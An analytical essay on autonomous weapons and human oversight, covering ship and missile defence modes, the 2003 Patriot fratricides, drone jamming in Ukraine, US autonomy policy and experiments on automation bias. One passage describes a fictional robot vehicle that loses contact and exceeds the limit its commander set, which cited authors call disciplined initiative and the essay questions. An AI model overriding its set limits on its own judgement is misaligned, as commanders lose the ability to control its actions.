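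The hypersonic missile in the last row flies at about five times the speed of sound, yet it leaves more time than either of the low-flying missiles that the ship has to detect by itself. Decision time here depends more on when the ship detects the attack than on the missile's speed. A navy can therefore gain time by putting a radar on an aircraft, as long as the aircraft is flying when the attack comes and can pass its data to the ship.

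### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

Defensive systems usually let the crew choose how much to delegate:

| Mode | What the computer does | What happens if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the tracks | The weapon doesn't fire |
| Semi-automatic | Picks out threats and prepares the shot | The weapon doesn't fire |
| Automatic, supervised | Picks out threats and fires | The weapon fires |

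Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call the semi-automatic arrangement management by consent and the automatic one management by exception. These correspond to command by permission and command by negation among people. They, as employees of an American defence contractor, prefer management by consent because it keeps the operator engaged, but they make an exception when almost no time is available.

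American cruisers and destroyers carry Aegis, a system that connects radar, computers and missiles. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes its modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). The crew enters rules, called doctrine statements, that tell the computer how to treat a track (an object the system has detected and is following) based on features such as its speed, height and direction. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at any track that matches the rules unless someone blocks firing with a switch. The captain can therefore delegate the decision to fire at sea-skimming missiles but keep the decision to fire at aircraft.

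Phalanx is a gun with its own radar that serves as a ship's last defence. Its effective range is roughly a kilometre and a half, which a missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses in five seconds, so requiring approval for each burst would make it nearly useless. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, notes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that Phalanx has defended ships automatically for decades and that Israel's Iron Dome has a completely autonomous defensive mode. Such systems are his best evidence that autonomous weapons can be useful, but they mostly shoot at fast objects heading for the thing they protect, which are much easier to recognise than an enemy lorry on a public road.

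An operator can supervise an automatic system only if he notices trouble in time. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat whose propeller has caught seaweed. The software raises the engine power to hold the boat's position, so everything looks normal until the engine reaches its limit and the system suddenly fails. They call such automation brittle and want it to report how hard it is compensating while it still works. Their article proposes experiments but gives no results.

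### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, also has semi-automatic and automatic modes. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two losses, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that he had mistaken for an enemy one.

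A British board of inquiry, whose findings the UK Ministry of Defence released in 2004, found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because of a power failure. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.

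The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. A human in the loop had approved the shot. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short delay would probably have helped, even if nobody had used it to check anything.

By Scharre's account, the automatic mode mattered more in the loss of the F/A-18. The Patriot network showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready" as a preparation. One battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further order once its launchers were ready.

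In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, which never came. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

The two losses were 18% of the Patriot batteries' eleven hits. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, the error rate looks very low, at about one in 20,000, but many of those flights never came near a Patriot. The mode the batteries used would have been sensible under heavy missile attack but was dangerous with so many friendly aircraft overhead, and the batteries did not change modes when it became clear which situation they were in.

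### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a September 2026 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Small attack drones there normally need a pilot who watches their video and steers. A jammer near the target can cut the pilot's link to the drone during the final approach, and so can a hill or a row of trees as the drone descends.

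RUSI reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, though jamming was only one reason. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote that software that steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. The figures are rough, and they compare drones that work as intended with drones under heavy jamming, but even half that gain would explain why both armies want the software.

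This kind of delegation is narrow because only the steering passes to the machine. The pilot chooses a vehicle on his screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone flies the last 500 metres alone, which takes 25 seconds at 20 metres a second. If the link fails before the pilot has found a target, steering software doesn't help, and the designer has to decide whether the drone should turn back, crash or look for a target itself.

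Finding a target is much harder than following one. The Ukrainian developer who spoke to Livingstone blamed camouflage for the many targets that target-finding software misses. The evidence from Ukraine therefore supports letting a machine finish an attack that a person has begun, but gives much weaker support to letting it choose whom to attack.

Forces can also protect the link by using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which a radio jammer cannot affect. Both sides have flown large numbers of them. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag, and its length limits the range. But where fibre works, the pilot keeps control until impact, so jamming is no longer a reason to delegate control.

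### One operator, several machines

Suppose the links hold and the battalion at the river has a handful of uncrewed vehicles, each of which now and then needs a person's decision. A common estimate of how many one operator can supervise, known as fan-out, is

1 + (time a machine runs unattended ÷ time each intervention takes).

If a vehicle runs unattended for four minutes on average and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle an estimated 1 + 4/1 = 5 vehicles. While the first vehicle runs, the operator spends a minute on each of the other four, then returns to the first just as it needs attention again.

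That works only if the vehicles take turns. In practice two of them may reach a blocked road at the same moment, and then one has to wait. If the times vary at random around the same averages, standard queueing theory gives these results:

| Vehicles | Share of time operator is busy | Average wait before he responds | Vehicles running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 28 seconds | 2.2 |
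| 5 | 80% | 1 minute 15 seconds | 3.2 |
| 10 | 99% | 5 minutes | 4.0 |

With five vehicles, the operator is idle a fifth of the time, yet each vehicle waits longer for help than the help itself takes. Going from five vehicles to ten increases the number running by less than one. Six of the ten stand still, so the force's own equipment creates a small hiatus.

A more careful version of the estimate adds the waiting time to the time each intervention takes. With five vehicles it gives 1 + 4/(1 + 1.25), or about 2.8. The force can raise that number by making the vehicles ask less often or by making the operator answer faster. If he spent only 15 seconds on each request, the simple formula would allow him 17 vehicles. The formula puts no value on a good answer, so it treats a careless operator as a productive one. (Whether 15 seconds is enough for a decision about a weapon depends on what he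 has to check.)

With a human on the loop, the vehicles do not stop to wait for the operator. But when one of five vehicles signals an attack, the operator is already busy with another about 69% of the time. If the attack follows thirty seconds later, he will often not see it until after it has happened, even though he still has the right to object and a report on the system would still list him as its supervisor.

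### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense sets out the main American rules in *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, even when an operator supervises it and can override it. Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, but a drone that follows a vehicle chosen by its pilot generally is not. Other countries may define the term differently. International forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

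The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define what is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. People can exercise judgement at the moment of firing, or hours earlier when a commander chooses where and when to switch the weapon on.

Developers have to test each system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The system must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. Operators must have understandable displays and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

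Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before they enter service. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon each time. The rule covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a drone that starts choosing its own targets when someone jams its link would need both reviews, even if a pilot normally controls it.

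The directive does not require senior review for some weapons used in defence under time pressure. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it must defend against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", in which the defender has very little time or faces too many weapons at once. It must be protecting a staffed installation or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, and may engage only materiel targets (objects, not people). A parallel exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. All these weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on testing and human judgement.

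The exemption suits the time limits of ship defence fairly well, since it removes a layer of approval only where the threat leaves little time. But restricting it to objects, not people, depends on the system identifying its target correctly, and in 2003 a Patriot computer classified a Tornado aircraft with two men aboard as a missile.

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to respect the chain of command. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the January 2023 version appears to be the latest one made public.

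CSIS would also widen the definition to treat the whole software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present text, a program that finds a target, another that ranks it and a third that assigns a missile may each fall outside the definition, though together they do most of what an autonomous weapon does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead proposes tightening the existing categories, because people keep confusing supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons.

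Other American documents suggest that policy is heading toward greater autonomy. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine predicts a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of present practice, but the doctrine plans for less human control. The Straits Times reports that Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, under a four-star officer, to build and supply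 autonomous systems for all the forces.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the Pentagon was working on its own rules, Anthropic, one of its suppliers, asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. Hegseth replied that the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, and the company sued.

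Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on the weapons themselves than their dispute suggests. In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said current AI was not reliable enough for them. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but objected to a company dictating the terms of the department's operations.

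If the Pentagon didn't intend the use, Anthropic's clause against it would have restricted the department little at the time, but it would have bound later decisions. The directive would not, because it permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, and the clause would have stayed in force if it did.

The Pentagon's objection also has some force. A contract is another limit written in advance, and a company lawyer might be the one interpreting it in an unforeseen case. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers a ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles. If a later model helped to coordinate such guns during a saturation attack, it might break a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", depending on the meaning of "fully", and a captain could not wait for the answer. The parties could have reduced this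 risk with an exception for supervised defence like the one in the directive, but that would not have settled who should make the final decision.

In his June memorandum, Trump sided with the Pentagon. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reports that the memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If agencies carry this out, limits on autonomous weapons will have to come from the government's own rules or from Congress.

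### Limits written in advance

In all these cases, people exercise their judgement earlier. The captain approves Aegis doctrine statements before the missile appears, and the pilot chooses the vehicle before the drone loses its link. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes formalising such decisions. She models this on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. A commander would similarly sign an "advance control directive" for a machine they will be unable to direct in real time.

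The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts and who answers for each function. Before signing it, the commander would work through many scenarios in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. The simulation would run slowly enough for him to follow each choice of a system that acts in milliseconds, and faster than real time for one that patrols the ocean for months. Her less controversial examples include robots searching for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She argues that any justified use of autonomous weapons should be covered by such a directive, but does not argue that their use is justified.

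The procedure would help assign responsibility if something went wrong, because investigators would know what the commander had authorised and been told. Devitt adds that a commander who received only partial information could not properly be held responsible for the result, much as a patient cannot consent to a treatment that nobody has explained.

Devitt admits that her medical comparison also raises the main objection. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but there is a good deal of evidence that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients seldom foresee the situation that arises. She replies that machines are easier to restrict than patients, so a commander might authorise only the functions he can plan for. That is reasonable for the machine's actions, but it does not restrict what the enemy, the weather or civilians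 do.

If ten yes-or-no facts matter to an attack, such as whether the vehicle is moving or whether civilians are near, they can combine in 1,024 ways. Twenty facts can combine in more than a million ways. Nobody can examine all of these combinations in simulation, and the list may omit an important fact. The Patriot's designers had listed features of anti-radiation missiles, and a Tornado jet returning to base without a working transponder matched enough of them to be classified as one.

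Limits on place, time and number of shots work better when something unexpected happens, because they cap the damage from a mistaken attack even if nobody foresaw the mistake. Suppose the battalion at the river launches its loitering munition, set to attack one military vehicle on the road to the bridge between 10:30 and 11:00. If refugees are driving an abandoned army truck, these limits would not protect them, but they would prevent the munition from also attacking a second truck or the next village.

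In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to give machines more latitude. They borrow Devitt's phrase but base their model on mission command. In their view, constant human control defeats the point of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. They see no gap in accountability, since a chain of people always decides to deploy the machine. They concede that a machine can't take part in mutual trust, but think a commander can have enough confidence in one that has passed its tests.

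Their illustration is a fictional robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. First, dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3%, and it only reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's intent was to save the soldier and avoid delay. Partway through the detour, the commander receives the news and approves.

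Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and a human driver who waited by the tree would deserve a reprimand. But the machine overrode the limit in the situation the commander had set it for. The story also makes the choice easy, since the soldier stays stable and the commander agrees afterwards. If the detour had led past an enemy position, the same reasoning would have looked like disobedience. Because the story is fiction, it can illustrate the model but can't show that a real machine would tell the two situations apart.

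An armed vehicle that gained more freedom when it lost contact would break the American directive, which requires a weapon to stop or get operator input if it cannot stay within the intended time and area. An enemy with a jammer could also choose when the vehicle gained that freedom, and could place decoys or civilians where it was likely to go next.

The alternative is to make the machine stop whenever it loses contact or meets something its orders do not cover. Whether that is wise depends on what stopping costs. Let *u* be the chance that an attack in such a case would be wrong, *H* the harm if it is, and *V* the value of the attack if it is right. Going ahead is better when

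(1 − *u*) × *V* > *u* × *H*.

Suppose a missile would kill all 300 people on a ship, and a mistaken shot would kill the two crew members of a friendly aircraft. If only lives count, the ship should fire unless the chance of error is above 99%. If the munition at the river would save one soldier by stopping an enemy truck but kill twenty civilians by hitting a bus by mistake, it should hold off when the chance of error is above about 5%. A commander could reasonably let the ship's gun fire when in doubt and order the munition to circle until its fuel runs out, even if both used the same software.

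## Whether people can check machine advice under time pressure

A commander who cannot foresee every case may prefer to make the decision himself, with advice from a machine. He then has to judge the advice before the opportunity passes, and checking it may take as long as working out the answer without the machine.

### The checking-time test

Let *m* be the time the machine needs, *c* the time a person needs to check its answer, and *h* the time the person would need to do the job alone. The advice saves time only if

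*m* + *c* < *h*.

Suppose the brigade at the river has one program that plans routes for supply convoys and another that searches drone video of bridges for wires leading to explosives. With invented figures, in minutes:

| Task | Machine | Check | Machine plus check | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a convoy route | 1 | 4 | 5 | 30 |
| Search a video; the program finds a wire | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
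| Search a video; the program finds nothing | 1 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

A good route is hard to find but easy to check, because the officer only has to look up the bridges on it and add up the distances. A wire is also easy to check once the program has pointed to it. But when the program reports that a video shows no wire, the officer has to watch all twenty minutes to confirm it. If one bridge in ten has explosives on it, an officer who checks every answer spends about 19 minutes per video on average, the same as without the program.

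An officer checking bridges for wires can save time by accepting the program's answer whenever it finds nothing. If one bridge in ten is wired and the program misses a fifth of those, he will wrongly clear one bridge in fifty. That may be acceptable, since a tired officer might miss just as many on his own. But he saves the time by not checking the program's answer, so the brigade needs to know how often the program is wrong.

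### Nuclear early warning

The same test applies to the argument by Amoroso and colleagues that checking an AI's warning of a nuclear launch may use up the time it saves. The time saved depends largely on what officers are waiting for. Suppose a missile takes 28 minutes to arrive, and officers recognise the launch from satellite data at minute 4. They want a second kind of sensor to confirm it, but their ground radar cannot detect the missile until minute 12. Leaders then have 16 minutes to decide. If software recognises the launch at minute 1, leaders still have 16 minutes, because officers must still wait for the radar. If officers also need two more minutes to work out why the software and the radar give different missile counts, leaders have 14.

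The software would help more if the delay came from interpreting the radar data. An early alert could also be useful for steps that officers can reverse, such as getting leaders to a telephone.

Officers could not safely skip the check, because tests can show how often a system is wrong but not whether it is wrong in a particular case. Amoroso and colleagues add that leaders need some of their time for legal questions, including whether a nuclear response would be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers call it putative self-defence when a state uses force because it sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. They disagree about whether such a mistake can justify the use of force, and have discussed it mostly in connection with cyberattacks.

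### Experiments with wrong advice

People may not check a machine's advice even when they have time to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant classified ten more aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the adviser was right and whether the instructions described it as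 extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that, when the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those who knew most 16%. A short introductory course might therefore make officers more inclined to follow a machine's advice, although the experiment compared different people and did not track anyone through a course.

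Switching isn't always a sign of bias. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, hardly better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. The experiment is also weak evidence about time pressure. People switched more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds more of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was also cut from ten seconds to seven. Horowitz and Kahn mention a limit for the first identification but not for the decision to switch.

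In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to show it, about 8% of the cadets' answers and 18% of the civilians' switched to the wrong one, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference.

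Horowitz and Kahn had argued that civilians would do this task much as military personnel would. The later result suggests that civilian samples overstate how often trained officers follow wrong advice. It is hard to tell by how much, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, and none of them had been awake for two days. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine did not mention it, as can be expected when filtering software discards a camouflaged gun.

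Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably misleading, because participants counted as following advice only if they switched to it, and the totals seem to include every easier round with AI advice. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and then heard the AI agree had nothing to change, but would apparently have counted as rejecting correct advice. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, 45% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of these "rejections" were probably agreement. The experiment therefore does not show whether cadets are too suspicious of good advice.

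An Australian experiment found no detectable effect from labels like those that object-recognition software produces. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play a gunner protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about twenty seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a phone or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels, and some of the labels were wrong.

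The sample was so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Even in the most precise estimate, correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by up to half without the result being statistically significant. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the stranger for themselves. An officer reviewing a list of targets often sees little beyond what the software displays, so he has less chance to notice when it is wrong.

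The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of its three researchers, describes them in a Carnegie Endowment essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. According to the essay, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

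This finding seems hard to reconcile with the officers who said they reviewed targets in Gaza in about 20 seconds each. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick reviews were probably wrong. But the experiment's results and the officers' accounts could both be right, because the experiment compared trust in two sources and the officers described how long they spent on each target. A person can trust a machine less than a colleague and still approve most of its suggestions after a brief look. People may also take more care when they know researchers are watching, as a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) suggested. More information made participants more willing to accept the machine's targets, but that is an improvement only if the targets were right.

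### Experiments that vary the time

A more direct test of time pressure comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first by themselves and then with advice from AI, with a time limit on half of the estimates. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%, the pathologist gave up a correct judgement of whether the percentage was above 25 for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the AI corrected a mistake. Chance could easily explain the difference between 38 and 29, and on average the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth.

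The time limit seemed to make pathologists rely more heavily on the AI, though it did not make them abandon correct judgements more often. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's figure and 1 means adopting it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that time pressure probably makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. It also finds that pathologists working alone lost accuracy under time pressure, and that the loss was less evident when they had the AI's help. All three papers appear to describe the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

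The pathologists are closer to military analysts than a general civilian sample is, because they are specialists judging images in their own field. But unlike pathologists, military analysts face an enemy who may try to deceive them. If the enemy learned what caused the software to make errors, he could trigger them when the staff were busiest, which is also when they would follow the software most closely.

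People also seem to check a machine less well when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose one tool is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 70% of the errors, while a better tool is wrong 1% of the time and its reviewer catches only 20%. Errors get past the reviewer in 3% of cases with the first tool and 0.8% with the second. The better tool is still much safer, but very little of that safety comes from its reviewer.

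### Blame, incentives and loss of practice

An officer may approve bad advice even if he has enough time and has noticed the problem. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone who overrides a machine will take the blame personally if he turns out to be wrong, whereas someone who follows it can blame the machine. Let *w* be the chance, in the officer's own judgement, that the machine is wrong. If he expects blame *R* for wrongly rejecting its advice and *A* for wrongly accepting it, he protects himself best by rejecting the advice only when

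*w* > *R* / (*R* + *A*).

If a commander expects four times as much blame for wrongly rejecting the machine's advice as for wrongly following it, he will follow it unless he is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. Giving him an extra hour to check the advice would not change that threshold.

Fear of blame could also make an officer refuse a strike. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action. An officer who has to approve each strike acts by approving, so he could expect less blame for refusing. That would fit the Israeli participants' reluctance when a strike might kill many civilians. An officer on the loop acts by stopping the machine, so the same fear would favour letting it proceed. A superior who judges his staff by the number of targets they approve gives them a reason to approve in either arrangement.

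People can also feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine. Dobos and colleagues describe this as moral buffering, in which a person follows the machine partly to avoid guilt if things go wrong. Hill and Gerras (2024) cite related research from outside the military, in which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when they believed an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If reviewers saw machine-selected targets the same way, they might become more willing to kill. So far this is only a possibility, and the Israeli participants became more reluctant when a machine supplied the target.

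Over months or years, people who rely on a machine may also lose the skill to check it. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral deskilling", the idea that ethical judgement weakens without regular practice. They insist that this danger is practical, not just theoretical, but their experiment could not test for it because it took only a few minutes per cadet. The idea is also plausible for technical skills.

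Loss of practice also distorts the checking-time test. Suppose an officer who used to plan a convoy route in 30 minutes needs 45 after a year of using the program. With the program he still needs 5 minutes, so it now appears to save 40 instead of 25, though it hasn't improved. He has probably also become worse at noticing a bad route. A force that compares a program with its current staff will count their lost skill as a benefit of the program, unless it recorded how fast they were before.

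### Slowing decisions or removing people from them

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that states should resist the drive to fight at machine speed. They want systems designed around the people who use them, clear responsibility at each level of command, and training against automation bias. They would write these requirements into a treaty or, failing that, into national doctrine and military manuals.

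Shereshevsky gives a reason for restraint that would apply even if reviewers caught every error. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. A system that produces fifty lawful targets a day, when people used to find a hundred a year, weakens that limit. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on such systems. These could presume a strike illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or permit civilian harm only when the target is of high value. Shereshevsky concedes that nobody knows whether a state set on widespread destruction would cause much less of it without the software.

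Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, start from similar weaknesses in human review and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. American policy assumes that people and machines together will outperform either alone because they have different strengths. Hill and Gerras doubt this for high-intensity war, in which sensors and uncrewed weapons will require decisions faster than people can make them. They expect officers who fall behind to improvise. Some will approve many recommendations at once or accept them without proper scrutiny. Others will change the system's settings without permission, for example by giving decisions a lower priority or letting the machine handle more cases by itself. The force would still claim to have a human in the loop, but the machine would often be making the decisions.

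Bundling can hide mistakes. If an officer approves a package of twenty targets and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the package has about a one in three chance of containing at least one mistake. Hill and Gerras compare such officers to two women in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they hide the unwrapped ones in their clothes and mouths. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

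Hill and Gerras think that machines able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They add that a machine programmed to weigh risks to people might make more humane choices than a hurried officer using a machine without that programming. Their essay plausibly explains how review breaks down but gives little evidence of how often it would. Even a poor reviewer can be better than none. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and a hurried reviewer catches a fifth of its errors, removing the reviewer raises the error rate from 4% to 5%. The time gained could easily justify that increase when missiles are incoming. When the targets are buildings that can be struck a day later, a commander could give the reviewer more time and probably get an error rate well below 4%.

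Which side is right therefore depends largely on who sets the pace. Hill and Gerras have the stronger case when the enemy leaves too little time for anyone to check the machine's advice, and Amoroso and colleagues have the stronger case when superiors have created the shortage of time, as the supervisor does with the conveyor belt. A high-intensity war would probably involve both situations, sometimes in the same headquarters on the same day.

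### Minimum review times

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would exempt defences against incoming munitions, such as systems that protect vehicles from rockets, and operational commanders could waive it. The armed forces could also require longer reviews where civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

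ARI bases the number partly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. Drivers need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which soldiers became much worse at telling friend from foe when position reports arrived about ten seconds late. That research concerns the age of the information, so it does not establish how much time a person needs to think. A driver can also see the road, while a targeting officer may have to open several files to find out why the software made its recommendation.

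ARI also cites the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, and says the operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry put the time at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, a five-second minimum review time would have changed nothing. The 20-second reviews reported in Gaza would also meet that minimum.

ARI's own opening example raises a similar doubt. A naval officer sees a 94% confidence score for an approaching attack boat, but has no time to ask whether the radio signal that the software matched to the boat really came from it. Five seconds would probably be too short to find out. The five-second minimum would mainly stop a force from setting up a system to attack as soon as the software recommends it.

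The rule would also need to specify whether it counts elapsed time or time spent on each case. If twelve recommendations appear at once and one clock runs for all of them, an officer could lawfully approve all twelve after five seconds, with less than half a second for each. Requiring five seconds for each recommendation would bring the total to a minute. A force could still avoid this by presenting the twelve targets as one package, so the rule would have to apply to each target.

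### Other safeguards for review

Some decisions need more than a few seconds, and a force can list them in advance. Good candidates are decisions where a delay does little harm and a mistake affects many later decisions, such as adding a building to the target database or lowering the score at which software nominates a person. The brigade could require two officers to spend an hour on each. Five such decisions a day would take ten hours of staff time, a substantial but predictable amount. Hill and Gerras' warning about altered settings applies here, because a busy staff will be tempted to reclassify a listed decision as routine. The power to change the list should therefore belong to someone who isn't responsible for clearing the queue.

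A force could also rotate its reviewers. If each officer spent one working day in five doing the analysis by hand, officers would keep some of their skill, and the force would have a current measure of how long the work takes without the machine. But only eight out of ten officers would then be reviewing on a given day. With 1,000 nominations to review in an eight-hour day, going from ten reviewers to eight would reduce the time for each nomination from 4.8 minutes to 3.8. The experiments described here did not test rotation, so the case for it rests on the general idea that skills need practice.

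Explanations might also help if they give reviewers something to check. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs encourage independent verification, while simplistic or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. For example, a link to the dated photograph behind a target lets an officer see that the picture is eight years old, whereas a statement that the site "matches known military patterns" gives him nothing to look up.

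The simplest way to monitor reviewers is to record how often they reject the machine's advice. A rate near zero is a warning sign if the machine is known to make mistakes, but a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are catching them. Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of its errors and wrongly rejects 2% of its good advice will reject 4.9% of all recommendations. A reviewer who rejects 4.9% at random will have the same rate but catch only about one error in twenty.

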